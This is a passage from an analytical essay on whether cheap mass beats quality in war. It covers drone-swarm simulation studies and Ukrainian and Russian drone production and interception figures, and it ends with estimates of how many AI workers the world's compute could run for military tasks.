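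In 1997, Thomas Keaney and, separately, Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts replied that Biddle gave too little weight to the weeks of bombing that had worn the Iraqis down before the ground attack. In a 2005 exchange about *Military Power*, Lawrence Freedman questioned whether Biddle had a theory of war or only of battle, since states also win and lose wars through politics, alliances and endurance. Skill is also hard to measure separately from results, because people who know who won tend to judge the winner's tactics kindly. The same difficulty affects Rotte and Schmidt's *On the Production of Victory* (2003), which analyzed battles from 1600 to 1973 and found that numerical superiority helped, along with leadership, morale and surprise.

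The coin-toss statistic is weaker evidence against the value of numbers than it seems. A large country may send only a small part of its army to a distant war, so national totals are a poor guide to which side had more troops in the fighting. States also avoid wars they are sure to lose. If the weaker side usually gives way without a fight when it is overwhelmingly outnumbered, the recorded wars are mostly those in which neither side had overwhelming numbers, and a count of winners will understate the advantage of having more troops. The case studies support Biddle better because they cover forces that actually fought each other.

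### Three models of an attack by 50 drones

A simulation avoids these confounders, because the modeler can change the number of drones and keep everything else fixed. But the modeler has to decide how the drones fly, shoot and get destroyed. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (Walton, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026) shows how much one such decision can matter. In its simulation, 50 drones fly towards a valuable target while trying to avoid the drones defending it. Each side's weapons kill more often at short range. For each number of defenders from 1 to 70, a program finds the defenders' flight paths that give the target the best chance of surviving.

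In a real battle, drones are destroyed at random, which makes the best paths very hard to calculate. The researchers therefore gave each drone a probability of having survived, which falls as the drone comes under fire, and compared three ways of using that probability.

- In the uncoupled model, a defender that is almost certainly dead still repels attackers at full strength.
- In the weighted model, a defender's effect on attackers shrinks in proportion to its chance of being alive.
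- In the threshold model, a defender counts fully until its chance of being alive falls to 50 percent, and then stops counting.

| Model | Defenders needed if attackers' weapons reach 10 percent farther | Defenders needed if defenders' weapons reach 10 percent farther |
|---|---|---|
| Uncoupled | 21 | 21 |
| Weighted | about 52 | 37 |
| Threshold | about 65 | 30 |

The uncoupled model underestimates how many defenders are needed because its program learns to place them where they will be destroyed but still block the attackers. Walton and colleagues call this "ghost herding". Destroyed drones don't need weapons to block, so the model's answer stays at 21 defenders whichever side has the longer range. In the other two models, only surviving defenders can protect the target, so the defense must be at least as large as the swarm when the attackers have longer-range weapons.

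The two models give different results because the weighted model removes drones gradually, while the threshold model removes them all at once. In the threshold model, the losing side reaches 50 percent first and then loses its fire and its influence together. This probably magnifies the advantage of the side with better weapons, which would explain why the threshold model requires more defenders than the weighted model when the attackers have the longer range, and fewer when the defenders do.

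The researchers then ran battles in which drones died at random, with 200 runs for each setting. The weighted and threshold models came close to the average result, while the uncoupled model predicted that the target would survive even when it was destroyed. An earlier version of the work, *Modeling and Control of Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements* (Tsatsanifos, Clark and colleagues, 2021), found the same in a battle of 50 against 50. These runs test the simplified models against the full simulation, not against real drones, and Walton and colleagues warn against treating 52 or 65 as the number a real defense would need. The change between the columns is more informative. Moving a 10 percent advantage in range from the attackers to the defenders cuts the number needed by 29 percent in one model and 54 percent in the other, so a small difference in quality replaces many drones.

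Movement also matters, much as Biddle would expect. In another of their examples, 25 defenders with better weapons faced 100 attackers. When the defenders stayed in place, some attackers got past and destroyed the target. The same defenders with the same weapons protected the target much better when the program planned their paths.

### The range below which extra defenders hardly help

*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) reports more than two million simulations of how numbers trade off against other qualities. In one scenario, an attacking swarm heads for a target and steers around the defenders, which fly toward the middle of the swarm. With 40 drones on each side and identical weapons, the attackers win because they spread out and leave the defenders chasing them.

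To compare many such battles, Clark and colleagues calculate an effective size for the attacking swarm. It is the number of defenders around which the result turns, and a secure defense needs about twice that number. Let *N* be the number of attackers, *r* the defenders' weapon range divided by the attackers', and *s* the attackers' rate of fire divided by the defenders'. When *r* is above roughly 0.6, the simulations fit this formula:

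effective size ≈ 5e^(−1.8r) × N × s^0.6

With equal weapons, *r* and *s* are both 1, and 50 attackers have an effective size of about 41, so the defense needs about 83 drones. If the defenders instead bought drones that fire twice as fast but reach only two-thirds as far, they would need about 99, so these drones would be worth buying only if each cost at least 17 percent less.

Under the formula, if the attackers double their number, the defenders can compensate by doubling theirs or by raising their rate of fire about 3.2 times. The square law would require four times the rate of fire and the linear law twice, so these simulated swarms fall between the two laws.

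The formula no longer holds when the defenders' weapon range falls below a critical value. The attackers' effective size then rises 10 to 100 times, whatever the range of their own weapons, so the defense needs 10 to 100 times as many drones to stop the same swarm. This is probably because attackers start to turn away at a fixed distance from each defender. Defenders whose weapons are effective only at much shorter distances rarely get a good shot, and adding more of them mostly adds drones that cannot hit anything. The simulated weapons lose effect smoothly with distance, so the modelers did not build this threshold into the program. They also kept the turning distance the same in every run, so we do not know how the critical range would change if attackers were more or less evasive.

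*Modeling drone swarms with a PDE extension of Lanchester's laws* (Randow, Allaire and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US Military Academy at West Point, treats each swarm as a cloud moving along a line instead of as separate drones. The attackers fly towards a target without shooting back, past a fixed defense and a mobile one that turns to pursue them. If the defenders' weapons could reach the whole line, the attackers would start losing drones at once, and with the study's standard values less than 1 percent would remain after five units of time. If the weapons reach only a short distance, they lose none until the swarms meet, after about twelve units. The fixed defense can then fire only briefly as the attackers pass, while the mobile defense can keep firing as it follows them.

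The West Point model also covers interceptors that destroy themselves when they hit. If each interceptor kills one attacker, a hundred of them can stop at most a hundred attackers, however early they find the swarm or however well they are flown. Only a defense that kills more than one attacker per interceptor can exceed that limit. The model can't be used to test whether the linear law or the square law applies to drone swarms, because it is built on the linear law's assumption that losses depend on the numbers on both sides.

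### Sensing and coordination

In Clark and colleagues' second scenario, underwater drones divide up an area and search it in parallel strips, with no enemy swarm present. Some drones are lost at random, along with any findings they haven't yet passed to a neighbor. The useful size of the search force is the number of drones times their speed and sensing range, divided by the size of the area and the rate of loss. Doubling the sensing range therefore increases coverage as much as doubling the number of drones.

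Communication has a larger effect. Drones that share findings and take over the strips of lost neighbors cover almost the whole area once this measure reaches about 1, while for drones that do not communicate it has to exceed 10. A force without communication needs about three times as many drones as a communicating force to cover 20 percent of the area, and roughly ten times as many to cover 80 percent. Once a communicating force covers nearly the whole area, extra drones add very little.

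In a third scenario, defenders chase attackers who scatter and do not fight back. A standard program sends each defender after the most urgent target nearby, and the number of defenders needed to keep up grows as the number of attackers to the power 2/3. When Clark and colleagues had a program plan all the paths together, the exponent fell to about 1/3, a result they call preliminary. With eight times as many attackers, a defense using the standard program would need four times as many defenders, while one using planned paths would need only about twice as many. In one case, the planned defense destroyed every target with five drones, while the standard program used all ten.

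AI workers could in principle do such planning, since it is mental work. But the gain comes from the quality of the plan, so a thousand more planners would help only if they produced a better one in time. These simulations also make coordination easier than it would be in war. The searching drones learn of a loss immediately, and the pursuing drones know where every other drone is. Clark and colleagues leave delays and lost messages for later work, although an enemy with radio jammers would try to cause both.

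## What drone warfare shows about cheap mass

In the simulations by Clark and colleagues, no enemy jams the drones' radios. In Ukraine, both sides jam each other constantly and fly cheap drones in enormous numbers, so the war is a much harder test of whether quantity can make up for quality. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot steers through an onboard camera and usually crashes into the target. Russia also sends larger drones, such as the Iranian-designed Shahed, against cities and power stations far behind the front.

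### Production and the cost of a hit

US Army colonel Erik Davis writes in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that Ukraine can afford to make about four million drones a year, and that one Javelin, the US Army's guided anti-tank missile, costs as much as 130 FPV drones.

Independent estimates support the production figure. TechRadar's *'More than any other country in the world'* (2026) reports that analysts put Ukraine's output at roughly four million drones in 2025 and expect five or six million in 2026. Higher numbers often describe what factories could build with enough funding. For example, *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026) relays a statement about capacity by Ukraine's security council. Growth is also hard to measure. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that deliveries to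 the ministry's purchasing agency rose almost 3.7 times in a year, far faster than the analysts' estimate of total output. Part of that rise may come from the agency buying a larger share of the drones.

The Javelin comparison depends on which drone we price. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, gives $300 to $500 in Focus' *Менше 1000 доларів* (2026), while *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026), an article in Small Wars Journal, uses about $1,200. At those prices, 130 drones cost $39,000 to $156,000. Davis assumes that one FPV in ten succeeds, which gives 13 times the effect of a Javelin for the same money. That success rate is reasonable for difficult targets. The Small Wars Journal article cites data from Ukrainian special operators in which a heavily protected armored vehicle took 10 to 15 FPVs to disable, so 130 drones would disable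 9 to 13 vehicles. Davis's calculation also counts every Javelin as a kill, which favors the missile.

Soldiers on foot are cheaper to hit. Brovdi puts the cost at $882 for each confirmed Russian casualty, according to Focus, but this covers only the drones his units used up, not the pilots' pay and training or the cost of the people who find targets and deliver supplies.

### How many get through

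Cheap weapons are worth their price only if enough of them reach their targets. Ukraine publishes interception figures for several kinds of Russian weapon. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) gives totals for October, and UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* gives weekly figures. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) covers the smaller Lancet and Molniya drones that Russia uses near the front, and NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) covers missiles.

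| Russian weapon | Period in 2026 | Share that Ukraine reports stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional Shaheds | October | 89 percent |
| Jet-powered Shaheds | October | 66 percent |
| Conventional Shaheds and decoys | November 22–28 | 91 percent |
| Jet-powered Shaheds | November 22–28 | 77 percent |
| Lancet and Molniya drones | October 29 – November 4 | 91 percent |
| Ballistic and hypersonic missiles | September to November | 8 percent |

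These figures are one side's wartime claims, and outsiders can't easily check them. If they are roughly right, speed greatly improves a drone's chance of getting through. In October, 34 percent of jet Shaheds got through, compared with 11 percent of conventional ones, so one jet was worth about three conventional drones. In the November week, Ukraine failed to shoot down 255 jets and roughly 70 other drones, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026).

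When Ukraine's defenses caught up with the number of drones Russia was launching, Russia made its attacks more effective again by improving the drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Russia expanded its drone factories early in the year while Ukraine built up a force of cheap interceptor drones. Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week of May, but Ukraine shot down a large share, and Russian launches then declined. Russia responded with better, jet-powered drones. It launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine stopped began to fall. Extra pilots would not have helped Russia much, since long-range drones usually follow a programmed route.

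In the week that Libertad Digital describes, Russia used 7,947 Lancets and Molniyas. Defenses intercepted 91 percent of them, but about 720 got through. A basic Molniya costs around $1,500, so at that interception rate Russia would spend more than $16,000 for each one that arrived. A Lancet can cost $68,000, which would bring the cost of each arrival to about $750,000. Russia could afford to lose 91 percent of its Molniyas, but losing Lancets at that rate would be ruinously expensive.

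The defender's costs matter too. Davis says that the United States spent $5 billion in a year on fighting the Houthis without measurably reducing the harm to shipping. His comparison of weapon prices is weaker evidence. He compares Houthi drones that cost $2,000 to $20,000 with the SM-3, an American naval interceptor that costs more than $15 million, a ratio of at least 750 to 1. But the SM-3 is made to hit ballistic missiles above the atmosphere, so its price is a poor guide to the cost of stopping a drone. A defender should also weigh an interceptor's cost against the value of what it protects, and even an expensive missile is worth firing if it saves a warship. Ukraine's interceptor drones are a more promising answer, because they let the defender use cheap mass as well.

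Iran used the same kind of weapon against richer opponents in 2026. The Economist's *Stronger together* (2026) reports that in a few weeks Iran fired thousands of large drones at cities, airfields and oil facilities across the Middle East. *How drones have changed the nature of war* (2026), an Axios report reposted by prorevnews, puts the price of a Shahed at $20,000 or more and argues that without drones a sanctioned and isolated Iran could have done far less damage to American forces. These accounts are good evidence that a poor state can keep attacking a rich one. Prices and launch totals don't show how many drones got through or what it cost to stop the rest, so the Ukrainian figures are more useful for judging efficiency.

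### Massed weapons against massed troops

Davis thinks that cheap drones have separated the massing of weapons from the massing of troops, which soldiers used to treat as one thing. Armies should still mass weapons, but concentrating troops in one place is now dangerous for most of the battle. He advises troops to spread out except during the assault itself, because a large group is easier to detect and each sensor that detects it can bring in more drones. He also quotes a warning that an infantry company may take a position and then be destroyed there.

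The front line largely fits this argument. Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) reports that drones now attack anything that moves in a zone that extends 20 kilometers, and that Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults. In UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026), Ukrainian serviceman Yegor Firsov says Russian assault groups used to have dozens of men and now often have only a few. By Ukraine's count, drones caused about 70 percent of Russian casualties in September.

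When the enemy scatters, though, each extra drone has less to hit. UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck* (2026) lists the drone strikes that Ukraine's defense ministry verified each month. They rose 63 percent, from about 157,200 in March to 255,930 in September. Over the same months, the Russian casualties that Ukraine attributed to drones fell slightly, from 33,989 (Focus) to 32,739 (Kyiv Independent). The extra strikes must have gone mainly into vehicles, ground robots, stores and other equipment. Ukrainian units also earn points for verified hits and exchange them for new equipment, which gives them a reason to record hits on small targets. Destroying a supply truck still helps, but in this period a large increase in drone strikes brought no increase in casualties, whereas under the square law every added unit is worth more than the last.

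UA.News' *Unmanned aerial systems killed more than 20,000 Russian soldiers in November* (2026) reports that the Russian casualties claimed by Brovdi's forces rose from 13,468 in September to 20,002 in November. The total number of strikes had hardly changed between August and October, so the more likely cause is that Russia was sending more men forward. A NATO official quoted in Lidovky.cz's *Bezprecedentní krveprolití* (2026) put Russian losses for the year at 455,000 against about 415,000 recruits, and said Moscow was accepting rising losses for shrinking gains.

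So far, cheap mass has mostly strengthened deterrence by denial, because it makes attacks slow and expensive. *Stronger together* suggests that swarms could reverse this by letting an attacker concentrate drones without concentrating troops. It cites Russian commentators who described a Ukrainian attack on March 13 with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front, followed by a rapid advance. This is one event, described by commentators on the losing side, and it is unclear whether the drones acted as a swarm.

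### The case for fewer, better munitions

The war in Ukraine may be unusual. In *Dispersed, Disguised, and Degradable*, Hvizda, Frederick and colleagues at RAND trace many of its difficulties to neither side controlling the air. They expect that Western air forces would control it in a war between NATO and Russia, and they judge that competence matters at least as much as technology. Small drones also depend on the weather, and adding pilots would not help them see through fog. On November 13, when Russia attacked in fog, the daily count of Russian troops hit by Ukraine's drone forces fell from 688 to 437, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*.

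*Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* makes a more detailed case by comparing FPVs with loitering munitions, purpose-built drones that circle until they find a target. It examines why the US Marine Corps bought loitering munitions even though they are more expensive. The model multiplies the chances that a weapon works, survives the enemy's defenses, hits the vehicle and disables it. The article then uses a deliberately pessimistic success rate to calculate how many attacks a brigade would need to disable 450 armored vehicles.

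| | FPV drone | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one | €1,000 | €35,000 |
| Success against undefended vehicles | 50 percent | about 80 percent |
| Success against well-defended vehicles | 19 percent | 47 percent |
| Pessimistic rate used for planning | 14 percent | 44 percent |
| Attacks needed for 450 vehicles | about 3,210 | about 1,020 |
| Total price | €3.21 million | €35.8 million |

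The author concludes that cheap mass works only under certain conditions, but on purchase price alone, the better weapon costs 11 times as much per success as an FPV drone. It succeeds about three times as often but costs 35 times as much to buy. Because each weapon can be used only once, strength doesn't grow with the square of numbers, so the comparison doesn't change. The success rates are the author's own estimates, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result.

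The argument for the expensive munition is that the drones' purchase price leaves out the work of transporting and flying them. Carrying 3,210 drones to the front is hard for a small unit on a remote island. FPVs also usually need one skilled pilot each, so an army that loses pilots faster than it can train them will fly fewer missions however many drones it owns. AI pilots would remove the need for skilled human pilots, but the unit would still have to get the drones to the front.

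### Six people to a drone

Drone pilots depend on many other people. *Stronger together* reports that even the smallest drone can require up to six people to control and maintain it, unless it follows a programmed path. Brovdi's forces make up about 2.5 percent of Ukraine's military and claim around a third of Russian losses, but drone crews don't deserve all the credit for those losses. Brovdi himself says, in Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones killing Russian troops faster than Moscow can replace them* (2026), that "a whole machine must work behind" each pilot, and his critics say his units receive more resources than others. Some of the credit also belongs to the infantry who hold the line and force the Russians to attack it.

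Suppose a force has 6,000 people in crews of six, so it can keep 1,000 drones in use. AI then takes over the work of some people in each crew, and the force retrains them to load, repair and transport drones. The total stays at 6,000 people.

| People replaced in each crew of six | Drones in use | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 20 percent |
| 2 | 1,500 | 50 percent |
| 3 | 2,000 | 100 percent |
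| 5 | 6,000 | 500 percent |

If a crew has *c* people and AI replaces *r* of them, the number of drones grows by a factor of *c*/(*c* − *r*). Replacing the pilot and navigator in a crew of six would give 50 percent more drones.

The table may understate the gain if loaders spend much of their time waiting. Suppose two people fly each drone for 30 minutes, while the other four need only ten minutes to prepare the next one. With human pilots, the crew launches two drones an hour. With AI pilots, the four loaders could launch six an hour, or nine if the two former pilots helped them. The crew would then use up drones 4.5 times as fast as before, so the supply of drones might limit launches before the number of loaders did. How much AI pilots add therefore depends on how busy the ground crew already is, which an army could easily measure.

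None of this requires a pilot better than a competent human. Copying an elite pilot into every drone would also produce more hits, but that gain would come from the pilot's skill.

Replacing the loaders is harder because it takes robots as well as software. Davis observes that more drones currently require more people, and that AI can replace a lawyer more easily than a mechanic. Someone must still fit the explosives, change the settings and recover the heavy ground drones that break down.

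### Why the AI pilot stays on the ground

An AI that could fly, search and judge targets as well as a human pilot would be most useful on the drone itself, but large models need too much hardware to run there. Davis estimates that an Nvidia H100, a data-center processor, would weigh about 1.5 kilograms with a spare battery, and that a small drone could power it for about ten seconds.

Ten seconds seems too pessimistic. An H100 draws at most about 700 watts, so a 100 watt-hour battery weighing roughly half a kilogram could run it for eight or nine minutes. But carrying that battery would mean less explosive or less flying time on a drone that may itself weigh less than a kilogram. The chip also costs tens of thousands of dollars, which is too much to lose on every mission of a one-way drone meant to cost $500.

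One chip could not run the largest models anyway. Davis notes that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, takes up 700 gigabytes and would fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Running a model is much harder than storing it, because the model must fit in the processor's own fast memory, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. DeepSeek-V3 would need nine H100s, together weighing more than 13 kilograms by Davis's figure for one chip. Smaller models need far less memory. Chips and batteries are also improving, so drones will be able to run larger models over time.

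Most drones currently leave heavy computing to a ground station, so the AI depends on the link between them. Jamming a radio link cuts off an AI pilot just as it does a human one, and a single jammer can cut off every drone in the area at once. Armies get around jamming with methods such as relay drones and thin optical fiber that unrolls behind the drone. According to Davis, each side in Ukraine often adapts to the other's latest measure in less than 12 weeks. A million AI pilots in a distant data center could therefore control only the drones they could keep a link to.

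Meanwhile, simpler software on the drone already does some of the pilot's work. *Stronger together* describes several systems:

- Pasika, made by the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, lets drones fly to a chosen area by themselves and circle there until an operator assigns targets.
- Skynode, a kit from the American company Auterion, adds autonomous navigation and can lock on to a target. Auterion has sent tens of thousands to Ukraine, and its Nemyx software lets drones divide up targets and take over from any that are lost.
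- Software from another Ukrainian company, Swarmer, let one operator control a scout and two bombers in combat, and the company has tested groups of 25.

RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* describes swarms as technology that lets one operator control several machines. Such software reduces the number of pilots needed and doesn't require human-level AI. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, mainly because radio networks that let so many drones share data are hard to build.

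Human-level AI would have a narrower job than piloting drones. Onboard software can fly the last stretch after the link fails, while an AI worker on the ground decides where to send the drones and which targets to prioritize. This work requires occasional images and short orders instead of continuous video, so its communications should be harder to jam.

### A Chinese argument for winning by quantity

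Chinese military writers have taken up the same idea. On March 17, 2026, PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's armed forces, published an article on "winning by quantity" with drone swarms. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) summarizes it for the US Army War College. The article cites the square law and argues that large numbers of small, cheap, connected drones could to some extent replace expensive precision weapons. It adds that because drones don't tire or suffer mental stress in a long battle, numbers can partly make up for differences in morale and training.

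The square law is a weak foundation for this argument, since one-way drones fit the salvo model better. The article's practical conditions for winning by quantity are sounder: low costs, mass production and enough logistics to keep drones flowing to the units that use them. Those logistics depend on loaders and drivers, whom AI pilots do not replace.

The article also calls for human command, with people keeping strategic judgment, planning and the response to sudden developments. McCauley finds the same emphasis on human control in other Chinese writing on AI in war, and thinks it could lessen the effect of autonomous systems. The article is a proposal by theorists and may not become policy. It envisions large numbers of machines, but would leave to people the planning that millions of AI workers might do.

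## Estimates of how many AI workers a state could run

Researchers usually estimate how many AI workers a given stock of inference compute could run with a single division:

number of AI workers = computing done in a day ÷ computing needed for one worker's day

Chip sales and usage figures give a rough idea of how much computing a state has. How much each AI worker needs is harder to estimate, because nobody has recorded how much computing an AI uses to do a human professional's whole job. Different methods give estimates that differ by a factor of hundreds for the same hardware.

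### Three measures of a day's work

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) did the division for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They call their result speculative. They wrote for Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing power behind AI.

One estimate of how many tokens OpenAI produced daily combines two methods. The first uses press reports, which suggested that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s and used 44 percent of it, or about 480,000 H100s' worth, to run models. If the chips achieve 5 to 30 percent of their peak speed, they perform about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the hardware could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second method starts from usage, which was roughly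 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus another 25 percent for outside software that uses the model, that makes 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two methods gave a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day.

The oldest way to estimate how many AI workers a given amount of computing could run is to compare it with the human brain. A common but very uncertain estimate is that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day could run the equivalent of a little over 100,000 brains. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours as about 350,000 people working eight hours a day. This method assumes that an AI needs as much computing as a brain to do the same work, and there is no strong reason to expect that.

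Another measure is the speed of thought. If people think at around 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day contains about 240,000 tokens of thought, and 19 trillion tokens would equal a day's thought from 80 million people. This assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thinking.

The last measure counts finished work. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, has timed people on software tasks and given the same tasks to AI models. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens. At that rate, an eight-hour day of human work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens.

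| Measure of one worker's day | AI workers on OpenAI's hardware |
|---|---|
| Brain-equivalent computing, eight hours | about 350,000 |
| Human thinking, 240,000 tokens | about 80 million |
| METR's software tasks, 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |

METR's measure is the most useful for judging military work, because a commander needs finished assessments rather than a certain amount of thinking. But it is based on programming, and other work may need far fewer tokens. Epoch notes that GPT-5 translates with many fewer tokens than the human thinking rate would suggest. The same chips might therefore run far more AI translators for intercepted messages than AI hackers.

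Epoch combined the token measures into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The article's abstract gives "tens of millions" of workers, and its text puts the median at 500 times the brain-based figure, although its numbers imply 70 times. An earlier draft may have had a median nearer 50 million, which would explain both discrepancies.

The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do in October 2025. Extra tokens would not add workers for tasks that GPT-5 could not do at all. There would therefore be seven million AI workers if AI could do whole jobs using about the same amount of compute per hour of work. A human-level AI might need a larger model or more tokens, which would reduce the number in proportion.

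### Where the hundreds of millions come from

In a footnote to his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky based his estimate on the brain. He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. That many training operations would be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for one year.

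Both numbers are adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run each copy is a tenth of her central estimate, and substituting her estimate for his would reduce the total to 30 million copies. He says that using all her central assumptions would give more copies than his figure, presumably because the computing power used for training would also increase.

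The calculation also assumes a great deal of hardware. To do 10³⁰ operations in a year, a developer would need about 32 million H100s running nonstop at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, put all the AI chips sold worldwide at just over 15 million H100 equivalents, so Karnofsky's developer would own more than twice that stock. The amount is not absurd, though, because he set his scenario in 2036 and Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 alone.

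Other writers have reused the training hardware in the same way but counted tokens. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, calculated that the chips that trained GPT-4 could produce about 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies that each wrote about ten words a second. He expected each new generation to allow ten times as many, or 30 million copies of GPT-6. Aschenbrenner suggested perhaps 100 million human equivalents, on the assumption that leading models would still cost about the same to run while the supply of chips grew. These estimates also depend on the human benchmark. Measured against a person typing 52 words a minute, Davidson's 300,000 copies of GPT-4 would equal about 2.6 million people.

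### What the world's newest chips could produce

A state at war could use more than one company's training hardware, so the world's total capacity is a better starting point. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens Nvidia's Blackwell chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of these chips by the end of 2025, and they made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. After Epoch adjusted its hardware model to fit 111 recorded runs, its estimate for one rack of 72 chips fell from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second.

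The result depends heavily on how much text the model has to process in each request. To write one token, a rack has to fetch the roughly 500-gigabyte model from memory, along with the data it has stored about the request so far (the KV cache). Hundreds of requests can share each fetch of the model, but every request needs its own cache, which takes up about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens of input and grows with the input's length. The chips also have to process the input before they can write anything. With requests of 128,000 tokens, the world's Blackwell chips produce a fortieth as much text as with requests of 8,000.

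Epoch doesn't convert this output into a number of workers in either article, but dividing it by the 0.8 to 8 million tokens from METR's tasks gives a rough estimate.

| Input for each 1,000 tokens written | Output tokens a second | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 0.2 to 2 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 65 to 650 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 5 to 54 million |

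This calculation combines the number of tokens GPT-5 used with the cost of running Kimi K2.6. The two models have similar scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, but Kimi may need more or fewer tokens for the same task. The calculation also assumes that all work is programming and that every chip runs day and night, and it leaves out the 60 percent of computing power that is not in Blackwell chips. Kimi's output was priced at less than a seventh of GPT-5.5's, and Epoch thinks Kimi is considerably smaller.

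Much military work probably belongs near the bottom of the table, because an analyst's file may hold hundreds of reports and a hacker has to keep a large program in view. However, Epoch assumed that the chips read all 128,000 tokens afresh for every request, while real agents (AI systems that work through a task in many steps) mostly return to text they have already processed. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85 percent of agents' tokens on one large platform came from stored text. Rereading stored text takes much less computation, so the estimate of 5 to 54 million workers is probably too low for those who stay with one file all day.

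*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a calculation on the personal website 01.me, estimates that the whole world could run only 6.8 million AI workers in early 2026. It assumes that each worker writes 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week, or about 2.9 million a day. That rate is well within METR's range, so the low total must come from a low estimate of supply. Together the workers would write about 13 trillion tokens a day, and the figure deserves little weight because this is less than Epoch's median estimate for OpenAI alone several months earlier.

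### How fast the number grows

Epoch expects the capacity to run a model of fixed size to grow by a factor of about 3.4 each year. At that rate, the long-context total of 5 to 54 million workers at the end of 2025 would reach 18 to 184 million a year later.

Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times between mid-2025 and mid-2026, while raw computing power in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times. iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) attributes most of the difference to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A GB300, one of the newest Blackwell chips, has eight times the modeled capacity of an H200 from the generation before. The next generation, Vera Rubin, should bring only about a 2.2-fold increase, so Epoch expects growth to slow. The capacity index measures potential, and when Epoch checked it against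 a real model, the GB300 delivered about half of what the index predicted.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI chips could be made with the high-bandwidth memory shipped from 2025 through 2027, since the supply of this memory limits chip production. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, those chips could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the best models. Running continuously, the agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the figure would be about 8 billion. Slow data center construction could delay this.

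These totals count agents' working hours without adjusting for how much they get done. METR's figures allow a rough conversion to human hours. For a task that takes a person one hour, an agent that writes 35 tokens a second would need between 48 minutes and eight hours, and one that writes 100 tokens a second would need between 17 minutes and almost three hours. An agent's hour could therefore equal anything from an eighth of a human hour to three and a half human hours.

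Better software would let a state run more AI workers on the same chips. Epoch found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, so multiplying it by the growth in chips would count some of the gains twice. But a state that wanted only human-level workers could use the full saving to run more of them, rather than to make each one better.

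### From a world total to a military workforce

No state controls all the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google held about a quarter. All five are American companies, but some of their data centers are in other countries, where the US government could not easily take them over.

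If the United States gave a tenth of these companies' computing power to military work, that would be about 7 percent of the world total, enough to run roughly 380,000 to 3.8 million workers in the long-context case. A rival with 5 percent of the world's computing power that also set aside a tenth could run 27,000 to 270,000. Both shares are only illustrations, but the ratio between the workforces is more reliable than either estimate. If each worker needed ten times as many tokens as expected, both workforces would shrink tenfold and the American one would still be 14 times as large. The ratio would change if the rival had more efficient models or committed a larger share of its chips.

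The rival may find it hard to catch up by making more chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, to improve substantially by 2030, but finds that export controls limit the most important ways to do so. Epoch also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, would probably cut off both sides' supply, so each would have to fight mainly with the chips it already had.

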